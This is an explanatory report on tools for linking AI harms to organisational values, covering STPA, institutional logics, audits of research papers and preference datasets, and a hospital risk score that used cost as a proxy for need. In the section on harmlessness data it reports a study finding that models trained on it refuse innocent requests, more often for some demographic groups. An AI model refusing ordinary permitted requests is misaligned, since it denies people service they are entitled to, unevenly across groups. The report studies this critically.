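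The scenarios came from brainstorming, but people in the industry describe similar pressures. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who assessed the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. Several said product teams had an incentive to launch and could see risk work as a delay. An ethics analyst said the work was "not revenue generating". Some also said the team that found a problem might lack the authority to have it fixed. The interviews support the idea that launches often take priority, though they don't show how often this has led to harm.

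Comparing STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, shows what STPA adds. In the older method, an engineer lists the ways each part or step could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The three scores are multiplied to set the failure's priority, so a failure with scores of 8, 5 and 6 gets 240 out of a possible 1,000.

Rismani and colleagues applied this older method to the same filtering steps and found that a filter for removing other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often originate in marginalised groups, so the model might serve artists from those groups badly. They found the same problem with STPA, but only STPA exposed the late requirements, because the older method examined the filtering steps one at a time and left out the relations between teams.

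STPA can also reveal a danger when every part works acceptably on its own. A Dutch hospital has been developing a model to warn of sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. An audit of the model alone might find nothing wrong, yet a doctor could trust the alarm too much or misread it. The hospital's rules also affect the control structure. The alarm is just information if doctors may ignore it, but the software is in effect controlling them if they have to act on it.

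In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a simpler hazard analysis technique to fairness and used it to study recruitment at an industrial machinery company and a public institution of higher education. They found fairness hazards in up to 27 per cent of the elements of a recruitment process. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed remedies, which included independent review and collective decisions, were appropriate, but warned that local circumstances might make the remedies hard to carry out. Their agreement shows that the method produces sensible results, but not that recruitment became fairer.

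The lead analyst in the text-to-image study spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage, not counting the workshops and interviews. According to Rismani and colleagues, a bigger obstacle than time is that a company has to value safety enough to pay for the analysis and act on it.

### Structural transparency

STPA can show that a launch date might override a safety review, but it does little to explain why an organisation puts launches first. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) addresses that question by studying the decisions that shape how a generative model behaves, such as who rates its answers, which principles its developers write down and which tests it has to pass.

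Their main concept comes from organisation studies. An institutional logic is the set of assumptions that a social order, such as the market or the state, makes about what counts as a good reason. In a market, "it will make money" is a good reason to do something. In a profession, "it meets our standards" is a better one. Sarkar and Faik work with seven orders (family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation) and set out five components of an analysis:

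1. Identify the main and secondary logics behind the decisions. An analyst can compare the organisation's practices with a description of each logic, count telling phrases in its documents ("value for money" would suggest the market), or interview and observe its staff.
2. Establish how the logics are related, and in particular whether the secondary one really affects decisions.
3. Look at the field where people will use the system, such as higher education. A logic that is already present both there and in the system's development may grow stronger, unless the field has rules to contain it.
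4. Look for outside pressures on the organisation, such as regulation or protests, and check whether it has changed its practices in response.
5. Match each logic to its typical risks and harms, and use the facts of the deployment to judge which harms are likely.

The second component matters most for anyone trying to prove what a company valued. In a hybrid logic, two sets of reasons guide decisions. One restaurant, for example, had to cover its costs, but its social purpose also led it to employ disadvantaged young people under a government-supported programme. In a hijacked logic, an organisation uses the language of one order to serve the aims of another, as when a company talks about ethics to enter a new market but changes nothing else.

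Before deciding between the two, the analyst sets aside decisions in which the secondary logic could not have played a part. A company cannot hold a public vote on whether to remove illegal content, so the absence of a vote shows nothing about its commitment to the community. For the remaining decisions, Sarkar and Faik use three indicators:

- Durability: the secondary logic lasts over time and does not appear only when it is useful.
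- Integration: it affects core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and not just a few isolated decisions.
- Conflict resolution: the organisation has a credible way of settling disputes between the two logics.

For the fifth component they provide a table that links each logic to structural risks, and each risk to harms from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. In shortened form it looks like this:

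| Logic | Typical risks | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| State | Surveillance, control of information | Loss of privacy and autonomy, misinformation |
| Profession | Rule by experts, capture of regulators | Loss of agency, alienation, loss of services |
| Market | Manipulation, market failure | Lost opportunities, extra work for users, inequality, insecure jobs |
| Corporation | Priority for shareholders, corporate surveillance | Inequality, insecure jobs, loss of privacy and autonomy |
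| Religion | Persecution | Stereotyping, harassment, violence |
| Family | Nepotism, coercive control | Lost opportunities, violence, loss of privacy |
| Community | Conflict, closed circles of belief | Harassment, misinformation, stereotyping |

An analyst can use the table only to reason from a logic to its harms. Loss of privacy appears in the rows for the state, the corporation and the family, so an analyst who knows only that privacy was lost cannot tell which logic was responsible.

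### The university tutor

Sarkar and Faik illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical public university that buys an AI tutor for its large undergraduate courses. An outside vendor supplies the tutor under a long contract and trains it on the university's records of past student support. The vendor also chooses the preference data, the safety principles and the tests, and it may change its prices later. The university can adjust the tutor's tone and decide who has access. Officially, the tutor will complement human tutors, but internal planning documents mention savings on graduate students' labour. The graduate student association objects to the loss of work and to the use of its members' past tutoring as training data.

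For the first component, Sarkar and Faik find two main logics. Tutoring follows professional standards, but the university justifies buying the system by its need to compete with other universities, which is a market reason. They judge the relation between the two logics to be a hybrid. They count the contract's length as durability and see integration in how market reasons drove the decision to deploy. When conflicts arise, the vendor handles technical problems, and a university committee that includes faculty leaders makes the final decision on deployment, within the terms of the contract.

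This verdict seems too generous. A long contract shows that the tutor will stay, but it doesn't show lasting concern for good teaching. The evidence for integration is about the market, but the doubt is about whether professional standards have any influence. A university that publicly speaks of complementing tutors while privately planning to save money on them comes close to the definition of a hijacked logic. Better evidence would be a case in which the committee gave up a saving to protect teaching. The example includes no such case, so the indicators don't settle the question.

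The third component concerns higher education as a whole. Market reasoning already has some influence there, for instance in the competition for students, and the tutor could strengthen that influence. The university might then sell research services in an open marketplace, unless it has rules that protect academic decisions from commercial ones. For the fourth component, the graduate students' protest counts as pressure from a community. An analyst would interview administrators and students to find out whether the university had changed anything in response, such as its terms for sharing tutoring records.

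The final component combines these findings. The table links the market to insecure jobs and poorer service, which here would mean less work for graduate students and worse teaching. Faculty members on the committee may protect the teaching, but nobody with similar power represents the graduate students. Sarkar and Faik conclude that the harms to their jobs and to their rights over the data remain. Much of the harm to their work might not occur if the university let graduate tutors decide when to use the system and learn from it as part of their training.

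### What an analyst can find with each tool

All four tools apply to the filter that removes new English words. With the taxonomy, an analyst would record that the model serves some artists worse than others and may erase part of their culture. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, this is mainly representation bias, because the filter leaves those artists' language out of the training data. Using STPA, the analyst would look at the people who set the filter's threshold and the late requirements that forced them to guess. With structural transparency, the analyst would examine why the company put the schedule first, perhaps by comparing how often its planning documents mention competitors with how often they mention users.

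The life-cycle list is best for finding a faulty component or stage, and STPA for finding a faulty process inside an organisation or at the point of use. Structural transparency concerns the organisation's reasons and their effects on other institutions. The taxonomy covers harms to anyone from a single person to a whole society, but it does not help identify their causes. An analyst who used only the life-cycle list would probably recommend a better filter, while one who used only structural transparency might recommend changing how the company is governed and never notice that the filter had a bad threshold.

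The order of work depends on what the analyst knows at the start. An analyst with a complaint from an artist would begin with the harm and work back through the data to the decision, while one with a leaked memo about beating a rival to market would begin with the logic and look for choices it might have affected. The second route is more prone to confirmation bias, because almost any fault in a product is compatible with haste. The analyst should also look for faults that haste would not explain, and for products that the company rushed out without causing harm.

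### Where researchers take their measurements

All four procedures need measurements, and most of the available measures concern components. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers that tried to assess whether AI systems met ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57 per cent of the measures applied to the model and 43 per cent to its output, while only 25 per cent applied to the interaction between users and the output, and 16 per cent to the data. A measure could apply to more than one part of the system. Very few covered the system as a whole, and most of those were about energy use or emissions.

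The team found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. One typical measure counts how often a language model completes a sentence with something offensive. This count indicates a hazard, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the sentence or how it affected them. Some types of harm had no measures, including violence aided by technology and harm to culture or politics.

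Only about 27 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. None of the papers explained how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although many harms build up slowly. The database search ended in August 2023, so the review largely predates the widespread use of chatbots and AI agents, and newer studies may do better.

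Component measures are still useful, but Rismani and colleagues want researchers to distinguish measures of hazards from measures of harm. A hospital that finds a low error rate in its sepsis model has learned something worthwhile about the model. To learn about harm, it would have to follow the babies and record when doctors acted on an alarm, when they ignored one, and what happened next.

### From a plausible list to a proven cause

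The main objection to these frameworks is that they let analysts list plausible harms without showing that anything caused them. An analyst can list many ways a market logic might hurt someone or a late memo might spoil a dataset, whether or not any of them ever happened. A critic who dislikes a company can then present the list as if it were a finding.

The researchers concede much of this. Sarkar and Faik call the output of their table a "candidate" set of harms, which the analyst still has to check against contracts, policies and staffing decisions. They describe the tutor as only an illustration and leave a real case to future work. Rismani and colleagues call their text-to-image analysis a proof of concept and say that the hazards would change with the assumptions. Shelby and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a starting place for reflection. *From Silos to Systems* goes somewhat further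 and claims that STPA can make a harm traceable to a particular source. But STPA identifies possible causal chains, and the analyst needs other evidence to find out which of them occurred.

The text-to-image case shows how much the analysis depends on judgement. The two papers about it use the same six losses and almost the same three hazards, but they connect them differently. In the 2023 paper, harmful material in the training data threatens accessibility, quality and reputation. The later paper lists diversity in place of quality. Both versions are reasonable, and both draw on the same number of interviews and workshop participants. The later paper recommends that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, do the analysis and compare their lists. That would reduce the influence of any one person's views, but several analysts can still agree on the wrong cause.

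The seriousness of the objection depends on how the list is used. A company that wants to prevent harm doesn't need proof that late requirements have ever hurt anyone, since the scenario is credible and asking for requirements earlier takes little effort. Someone who wants to blame the company, claim damages or justify an expensive law needs more evidence, because for those purposes each entry on the list is a hypothesis.

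A company could fairly easily test whether late requirements contribute to harmful images. Suppose it has prepared 40 datasets. In the 20 for which the requirements came on time, reviewers find 3 harmful images in every 10,000, and in the other 20 they find 9. The difference fits the hypothesis, but the late projects may have been rushed in other ways too. The company could learn more by forbidding teams to filter images before the requirements arrive, starting with half of the teams, much as the financial firm introduced its call centre software. If harmful images became rarer in those teams' datasets and not in the others, the delay was probably part of the cause.

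Even that result would cover only the dataset. To connect the dataset to a harm, researchers would have to find people the images affected or look for statistical patterns across many recorded incidents. They would also need evidence that someone had knowingly put the launch date ahead of the review before they could connect the dataset to a value.

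## Research papers and training data: reading values from text

The memos and bonus rules that would show what a company prioritized are usually private, but research papers and some of the datasets used to train language models are public. Several teams have therefore searched this public material for values, using similar methods. They draw up a list of values, label sentences or conversations with them, and count the labels. The counts are evidence of what researchers praise or what a dataset contains, but not of harm to anyone.

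### What a hundred influential papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They chose papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 to avoid mistaking a short-lived fashion for a lasting priority. Acceptance at these conferences helps a researcher's career, and authors write to persuade reviewers from their own community. A paper's emphasis is therefore a clue to what its authors think the community rewards, which may differ from what they value themselves.

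The team of six read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each one praised. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added a new value whenever a sentence praised something not on the list. Later they merged values that largely overlapped, counting both accuracy and "state-of-the-art" results as performance, and ended up with 59 values.

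A label does not always mean that a paper achieved the value it names. The team applied the label "generalization" to a sentence stating that a paper "does not address the test loss", meaning the model's error on new data. This is reasonable, since researchers usually acknowledge that something is missing only when people value it.

Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers and generalisation, the ability to work on new data or tasks, in 89 per cent. Building on past work appeared in 88 per cent, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. The team also looked for autonomy, justice and respect for persons, and found them in none of the papers.

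Birhane and colleagues also graded how each paper justified its project. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need, 17 named a need without explaining how the work would meet it, 11 explained the connection to some extent, and 4 explained it rigorously. Ninety-eight papers did not mention possible negative effects, one mentioned them without discussing them, and one discussed them. The 98 included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video.

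Two people labelled 40 per cent of the papers, and they agreed about values 87 per cent of the time. Chance could account for much of that agreement, because most values are absent from most sentences. If two people each applied a label to one sentence in ten at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of sentences, mostly ones that neither had labelled. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If two people who each labelled one sentence in ten agreed on 90 per cent of sentences, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

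The team's agreement on the values in each paper was moderate (kappa = 0.45). It was higher on whether a paper justified its work by a societal need (0.60) and on whether it discussed negative effects (0.79). The annotators also largely agreed on which values were most common. So the ranking of values and the finding that papers rarely discuss harm are fairly reliable, but the label on any single sentence is less so.

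It is harder to tell how unusual this silence about harm is, because Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers instead of a random sample and did not compare them with less cited papers or with another discipline. One paper in the set describes algorithms for a geometric operation on vectors. It would have been hard to name a specific victim of that work, and a highly cited mathematics paper might well discuss society just as little. Possible victims of a paper on swapping faces would have been easier to identify.

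### Do these values centralise power?

Birhane and colleagues also argue, going beyond what can be concluded from the counts alone, that researchers currently define the top values in ways that centralise power. By this they mean that these definitions disproportionately benefit people who are already powerful and neglect the least advantaged.

Part of the argument concerns how researchers measure performance. They usually calculate the share of correct answers, giving every test case the same weight. Suppose 95 of every 100 test images show light-skinned people and five show dark-skinned people. Model A is right about 98 per cent of the light-skinned people and 60 per cent of the dark-skinned people, for an average of 96.1 per cent. Model B is right about 95 per cent of each. Model A scores higher, so its developers can report a record. This shows clearly how valuing performance can lead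 to a design choice that could hurt a minority, although a measure that neglects a minority does not necessarily make a powerful company stronger.

The argument about efficiency bears more directly on the claim. An efficient method lets people do the same work with fewer resources, or more work with the same resources. Among the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. Many presented evidence that efficiency allows larger models or datasets, and none presented evidence that it helps communities with little computing power. Papers that take large datasets for granted similarly favour those who can afford to collect and process them.

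The share of papers with at least one author from a company also rose, from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019. For a short list of very large technology firms, the share rose from 13 to 47 per cent. Counting funding as well as authorship, 79 per cent of the later papers had a corporate tie, compared with 45 per cent of the earlier ones. An automated study by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed put the corporate share of all papers at the two conferences in 2019 at 30 and 35 per cent, so companies seem to be especially prominent among the most-cited papers.

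All this fits the claim but doesn't test its main point. Whether a method centralises power depends on who uses it after publication and what they gain, and the text of a paper is weak evidence of either. Some of the sentences that the team quotes could support the opposite view. One describes an image model that beat the previous best with 8.4 times fewer parameters and ran 6.1 times faster. A large company could use that efficiency to build a bigger model, but a clinic with one computer might now be able to run a good model for the first time. In another, researchers complain that an earlier method needed 450 graphics processors for three to four days, so they clearly saw heavy computing requirements as a defect.

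The corporate trend also has several possible explanations. Companies may have brought their priorities with them, joined a field that already had those priorities, or attracted citations because they could afford larger experiments. Comparing older and newer papers would help, because if companies introduced performance and efficiency as values, those values should be rarer in the older papers. Birhane and colleagues leave that comparison to later work. They describe the corporate presence only as "consistent with" values that centralise power, and attribute the causal arguments to other researchers.

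Readers' politics may also affect how they interpret the counts. The team discloses that its members include grassroots and abolitionist organisers, so that readers can look for biases it missed. A reader more sympathetic to industry could take the same figures as a sign of healthy engineering, in which people measure their results and build on one another's work. The counts fit both interpretations, so to decide between them, researchers would need to follow particular methods after publication, recording who adopted them and how much it cost to compete with the leaders.

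### Letting software do the labelling

Reading 100 papers closely took more than a year, so automating the job would be useful. Birhane and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of the more common values, using the words in a sentence to predict its label. They judged the classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the right sentences with few false alarms. The score was about 0.5 or less for most values, but above 0.75 for performance and a few others that papers express in a small set of stock words. They warned against trusting the results for a larger set of papers, partly because classifiers trained on a fixed list of values cannot detect new ones.

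Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, got further with a list of only ten values. The list includes performance, novelty and efficiency, along with openness, usability, implications for society, and a category for fairness, privacy and ethics. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and wrote word lists to detect each value, which scored between 0.71 and 0.88. To their surprise, the word lists beat prompted language models on at least five of the ten values. (These were models available by early 2025 at the latest, so the comparison is no guide to what current ones can do.)

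They then applied the word lists to 226,600 abstracts published in 86 conferences and journals between 2013 and 2022. Research communities emphasise different values. Papers on operating systems stress efficiency and performance, while those on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, stress performance, generalisability and novelty. Researchers in human-computer interaction, computational biology and the ethics of computing mention openness more often, and novelty and efficiency less.

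This supports one part of the earlier argument, that doing computer science does not inevitably lead to the top values in machine learning. But the fields also have different purposes, and wasting memory makes an operating system worse whatever its designers believe.

Abstracts in AI fields mentioned seven of the ten values more often over the decade. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authors learned to state their values more clearly. If so, authors changed how they write abstracts, but their priorities may have stayed the same. Much of what the software detects is conventional phrasing. For example, it counts "propose a technique" as a sign that the author values novelty, but it would be hard to introduce a technique without some such phrase.

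### Seven values in three datasets

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to data for training language models on human feedback. They built a list of values from 120 articles, mostly in philosophy and ethics journals, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned the one value that seemed dominant to each of 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a large public collection of preference data. In a trial on 200 conversations, they agreed closely (0.85 on a measure that corrects for chance).

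Information seeking was the most common value, at 37 per cent, followed by wisdom and knowledge at 31 per cent. The first covers practical requests, such as where to get a flu vaccination, and the second covers learning for its own sake, such as which branch of the armed forces is the largest. Duty and accountability made up 10 per cent, and civility and tolerance 8 per cent. Empathy and helpfulness made up about 6 per cent, as did well-being and peace. Justice and human or animal rights was the least common category, at 3 per cent.

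The team used these labels to train a classifier, which they ran on the whole dataset and on two others. WebGPT Comparisons, from OpenAI, contains questions with pairs of answers, and Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with answers. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84 per cent correct. The classifier did worst on empathy and well-being. The table gives its results, in per cent, for the two most common values and the rarest one.

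| Data | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replies that raters chose | 33.84 | 31.71 | 1.76 |
| Anthropic, replies that raters rejected | 33.71 | 31.82 | 1.76 |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17 | 5.67 | 0.04 |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56 | 26.45 | 0.17 |

Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on such data may perform poorly in situations that call for empathy or a sense of justice. They propose that a model for medicine, for example, should have to meet a standard of ethical reasoning before deployment.

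In Anthropic's data, however, the labels seem mostly to reflect what users asked about. Preference training uses the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, but the two sets have almost the same mix of values. The table might look much the same if raters had always chosen the crueller reply. In one conversation, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply suggests redefining "woman" as "Wombo". Obi and colleagues placed this conversation under civility and tolerance, although they noted that such content could do harm.

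The classifier's design may have contributed, because it processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words). In a long conversation, it may never have reached the final reply, where the chosen and rejected versions differ. For the other two datasets, the team classified each question or instruction together with a single answer, so the analysis of those datasets did not include preferences.

Percentages also don't show how much material there is. The 1.76 per cent of Anthropic's data that concerns justice and rights amounts to about 3,000 conversations, compared with about 90 in Alpaca GPT-4 and eight in WebGPT Comparisons. A model might learn a lot from 3,000 varied examples and very little from eight, although 3,000 near-identical ones would not help much either.

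### What raters chose as harmless

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the replies themselves in the same Anthropic dataset. More than 1,000 papers have cited the dataset, and developers have used it to train over 200 models. To create the part meant to teach harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into a harmful answer, then chose the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm because it wanted a wide range of material. Their prompts ranged from violent crime to what someone might write in alphabet soup, and the dataset gives them all the same weight.

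Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that raters had preferred in these comparisons. They judged only 11.8 per cent acceptable, meaning the model refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The other 43.7 per cent were harmful, and raters had apparently chosen them because the alternative was worse.

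How much this matters depends on how developers use the data. A model can learn something useful from a comparison between a terrible reply and a merely bad one, as long as it learns only that the second is better. But developers often begin by training the model to imitate the chosen replies, including the bad one.

The audit also found a possible source of unequal treatment. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the prompts meant to provoke harm, while "American", "old" and "young" appeared more often in the ordinary requests for help. A model could therefore learn to treat any mention of Muslims as a reason for caution. To test the effect of the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models without extensive safety training, so that any caution they learned would come from the dataset. They found that training on the data could make models too cautious,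 for example by leading them to refuse innocent requests, and more so for some demographic groups than others.

This comes closer to showing harm than a count of labels does, because someone who is refused an answer to an innocent question about their own religion gets worse service. But the experiment measured replies to test prompts and did not follow real users. It was also too small to show how the large commercial models of the time behaved.

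### How a training mix changes a model's opinions

A controlled experiment can show more directly whether the balance of values in training data affects a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They paired groups that differed in party, education or religion, and kept only the questions on which the two groups' majorities disagreed, which left 200 questions for party. For each pair, they built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them.

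The main measure, the agreement score, is the number of the model's answers that match one group's majority divided by the number that match either group's. Suppose 70 per cent of the training examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions and the Republican answer to 15. Its agreement score with Democrats is 0.85, so it has amplified the imbalance in its data by 0.15.

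Every training procedure that Liu and colleagues tried amplified the lean in the training data on questions that the data covered. The amplification remained when they used the probabilities of all the answers, so it did not come only from taking each model's most probable answer, which can turn a slight lean on every question into a complete one. On questions that the data did not cover, the models shifted in the same direction but by less. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mix in the data.

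The team compared three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns to make a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one. In group relative policy optimisation, it produces several answers to the same question and learns from their relative scores. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, and some went on to one or both of the other methods. Models that finished with group relative policy optimisation amplified the imbalance least.

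These differences also affect attempts to correct a political lean. If a model leaned strongly towards one party, another round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed answers brought it back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation on the same mix left most of the lean in place, and removing it required data with a clear majority of the other party's answers. Some of the longer procedures did not restore balance in certain models with any mix. Smaller models trained on a leaning model's output also picked up the lean, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions.

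An auditor therefore cannot predict what a model will do from a dataset without knowing something about how the model was trained. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and did not measure effects on people. Liu and colleagues also chose to treat equal agreement with two groups as neutral and desirable because people with many outlooks use these models, but a developer might prefer to match each group's share of the population, or to have the model decline to take sides.

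### From computer vision papers to patents

In 2025, Pratyusha Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that follows computer vision research part of the way to its use, from papers to patents. They analysed more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. In a sample of these, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved extracting data about people.

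The wording of the papers makes this hard to count. Researchers in the field often call the people in an image "objects", according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which reports on an earlier version of the study. A search only for words like "person" would miss much of the relevant work, so the team labelled 100 papers and patents by hand and classified most of the rest with its own word list. Myra Cheng, a member of the team, told 404 Media that calling people objects makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. Her account of how researchers think is plausible, but counting how often they use the word does not test it.

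A patent is better evidence of use than a paper is, because somebody thought the invention worth protecting, but it doesn't show that the invention caused harm. Many patented inventions never become products, and extracting data about people isn't always surveillance. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid killing them, and it may use methods similar to those of a camera that follows a protester through a crowd. People also disagree about which kinds of surveillance are wrong. To connect a particular paper to a harm, researchers would have to trace its method into a product, find out who bought the product, and learn what happened to the people it was used to watch.

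### What the audits have led people to propose

Developers could test most of the changes proposed for training data. Obi and colleagues want developers to audit preference data before training on it. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that social bias, misinformation and leaks of private information may need separate remedies, which is difficult when a dataset puts them all under the heading "harmless". Liu and colleagues recommend checking a model's leanings throughout its development and again when someone reuses it.

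Changing what researchers work on is harder. In a Trinity College Dublin press release about the *Nature* study, Birhane says she hopes activists will use the findings to demand change. She also suggests that computer vision researchers could refuse to work on surveillance projects, protest against them together, or switch to studying the ethics of their field.

The most prominent attempt to change researchers' habits came in 2020, when the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. The requirement came before Birhane and colleagues released their audit, so the audit cannot have prompted it. But the papers they read all appeared before the requirement, so they give an idea of what influential authors wrote when nobody asked them about harm.

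The rule on broader impact statements was mild. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and the official guidance was brief, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021). The guidance included a note for researchers doing theoretical work who could foresee no effect on society. Reviewers checked whether authors had adequately addressed broader impact, but could not reject a paper for its statement alone.

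Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic datasets. This is the clearest sign of a practical effect, though it came from the ethics review and not from writing the statements. The advisers saw only about one in 700 papers, as the conference had more than 9,000 submissions that year (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*).

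The statements had mixed results. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that authors tended to discuss more benefits than drawbacks and often returned to well-established topics such as privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. Some investigated possible problems thoroughly, which suggests that writing a statement can make people think. Others had little enthusiasm for it. Birhane and colleagues quote the phrase "bureaucratic constraint" from Abuhamad and Rheault, who had surveyed researchers about the new requirement.

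Before the rule, nearly all of the influential papers did not mention harm. Afterwards, authors had to write something, so a rise in the number of statements only shows that they complied. A better test of the rule's effect would be to count how often authors dropped a dataset, limited the release of a model or abandoned a project, and compare this with a similar conference that had no such rule. *AI Ethics Statements* concludes that the first year, with little guidance and few examples to follow, was too early to judge the requirement's potential.

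For its 2021 conference, NeurIPS introduced a checklist on which authors report whether they have considered the potential negative effects of their work on society. The question no longer gives them an opening to advertise benefits, but ticking a box is also easier than writing a paragraph. Authors complete the checklist when they submit a paper, usually after they have done the work. They can still change how they describe the project or what they release, but it is too late to choose a different project.

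## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for need

The audits of papers and training data did not follow the people a finished system affected, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) came much closer. It examined a commercial risk score that a large American academic hospital used to decide which patients should get extra care. Companies usually keep such products secret, so outsiders can only guess why they treat groups differently. This team had the score's inputs and outputs, knew what its makers had trained it to predict, and could look up how ill each patient turned out to be.

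### How the hospital chose patients

The score helped select patients for a "high-risk care management" programme. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments, to try to prevent emergencies. They are expensive and have limited places, so hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who might benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The score in the study was one of the most widely used.

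The hospital obtained a new score for each patient in every enrolment period. Patients above the 97th percentile, 30 in every 1,000, went forward for the programme automatically. For the 420 in every 1,000 between the 55th and 97th percentiles, primary care doctors received background information and a prompt to consider whether the programme would help. Only 1.3 per cent of patients in the sample enrolled, partly because of eligibility rules.

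The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white. All of them had health insurance.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The model used the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. This prediction was the risk score, and the hospital treated a high score as a sign of great need.

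Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26 per cent. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in blood sugar control implied a 30 per cent difference in mortality, based on estimates from earlier research. The tests and readings are useful because a count of conditions depends partly on which illnesses doctors have diagnosed.

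The score did, though, predict costs accurately for both groups. Black patients with the median score later cost $5,147 on average, and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether equal scores meant equal costs (one of several competing definitions of fairness) would have found almost nothing wrong.

Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. The gap was still $1,144 when the team compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Spending on Black patients was also lower for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

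Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish why spending differed, but they suggest some likely reasons. Even an insured patient needs transport, time off work and perhaps childcare to see a doctor, and these are harder to arrange for people with little money. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

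### Two patients with the same four conditions

Suppose Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, each have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Carol sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $6,000 per condition, or $24,000 a year. Denise can't easily leave work, so she misses many appointments, and her care costs $4,500 per condition, or $18,000 a year. The model predicts both totals exactly, and the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000.

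Carol gets a nurse, but Denise wouldn't qualify for one unless she had a fifth condition, which would bring her predicted cost to $22,500. An engineer who compared the predictions with the bills would still find no error.

Denise might also gain more from the programme, since a nurse could help her rearrange the appointments she misses. If nobody does and she is hospitalised for her diabetes, her costs will rise and she may qualify the following year, after the kind of emergency the programme is meant to prevent.

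### What the 46.5 per cent means

In the real data, Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off and about 12 per cent of the sample. Those two figures alone don't show that the score served Black patients well, because they were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the size of the disparity. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

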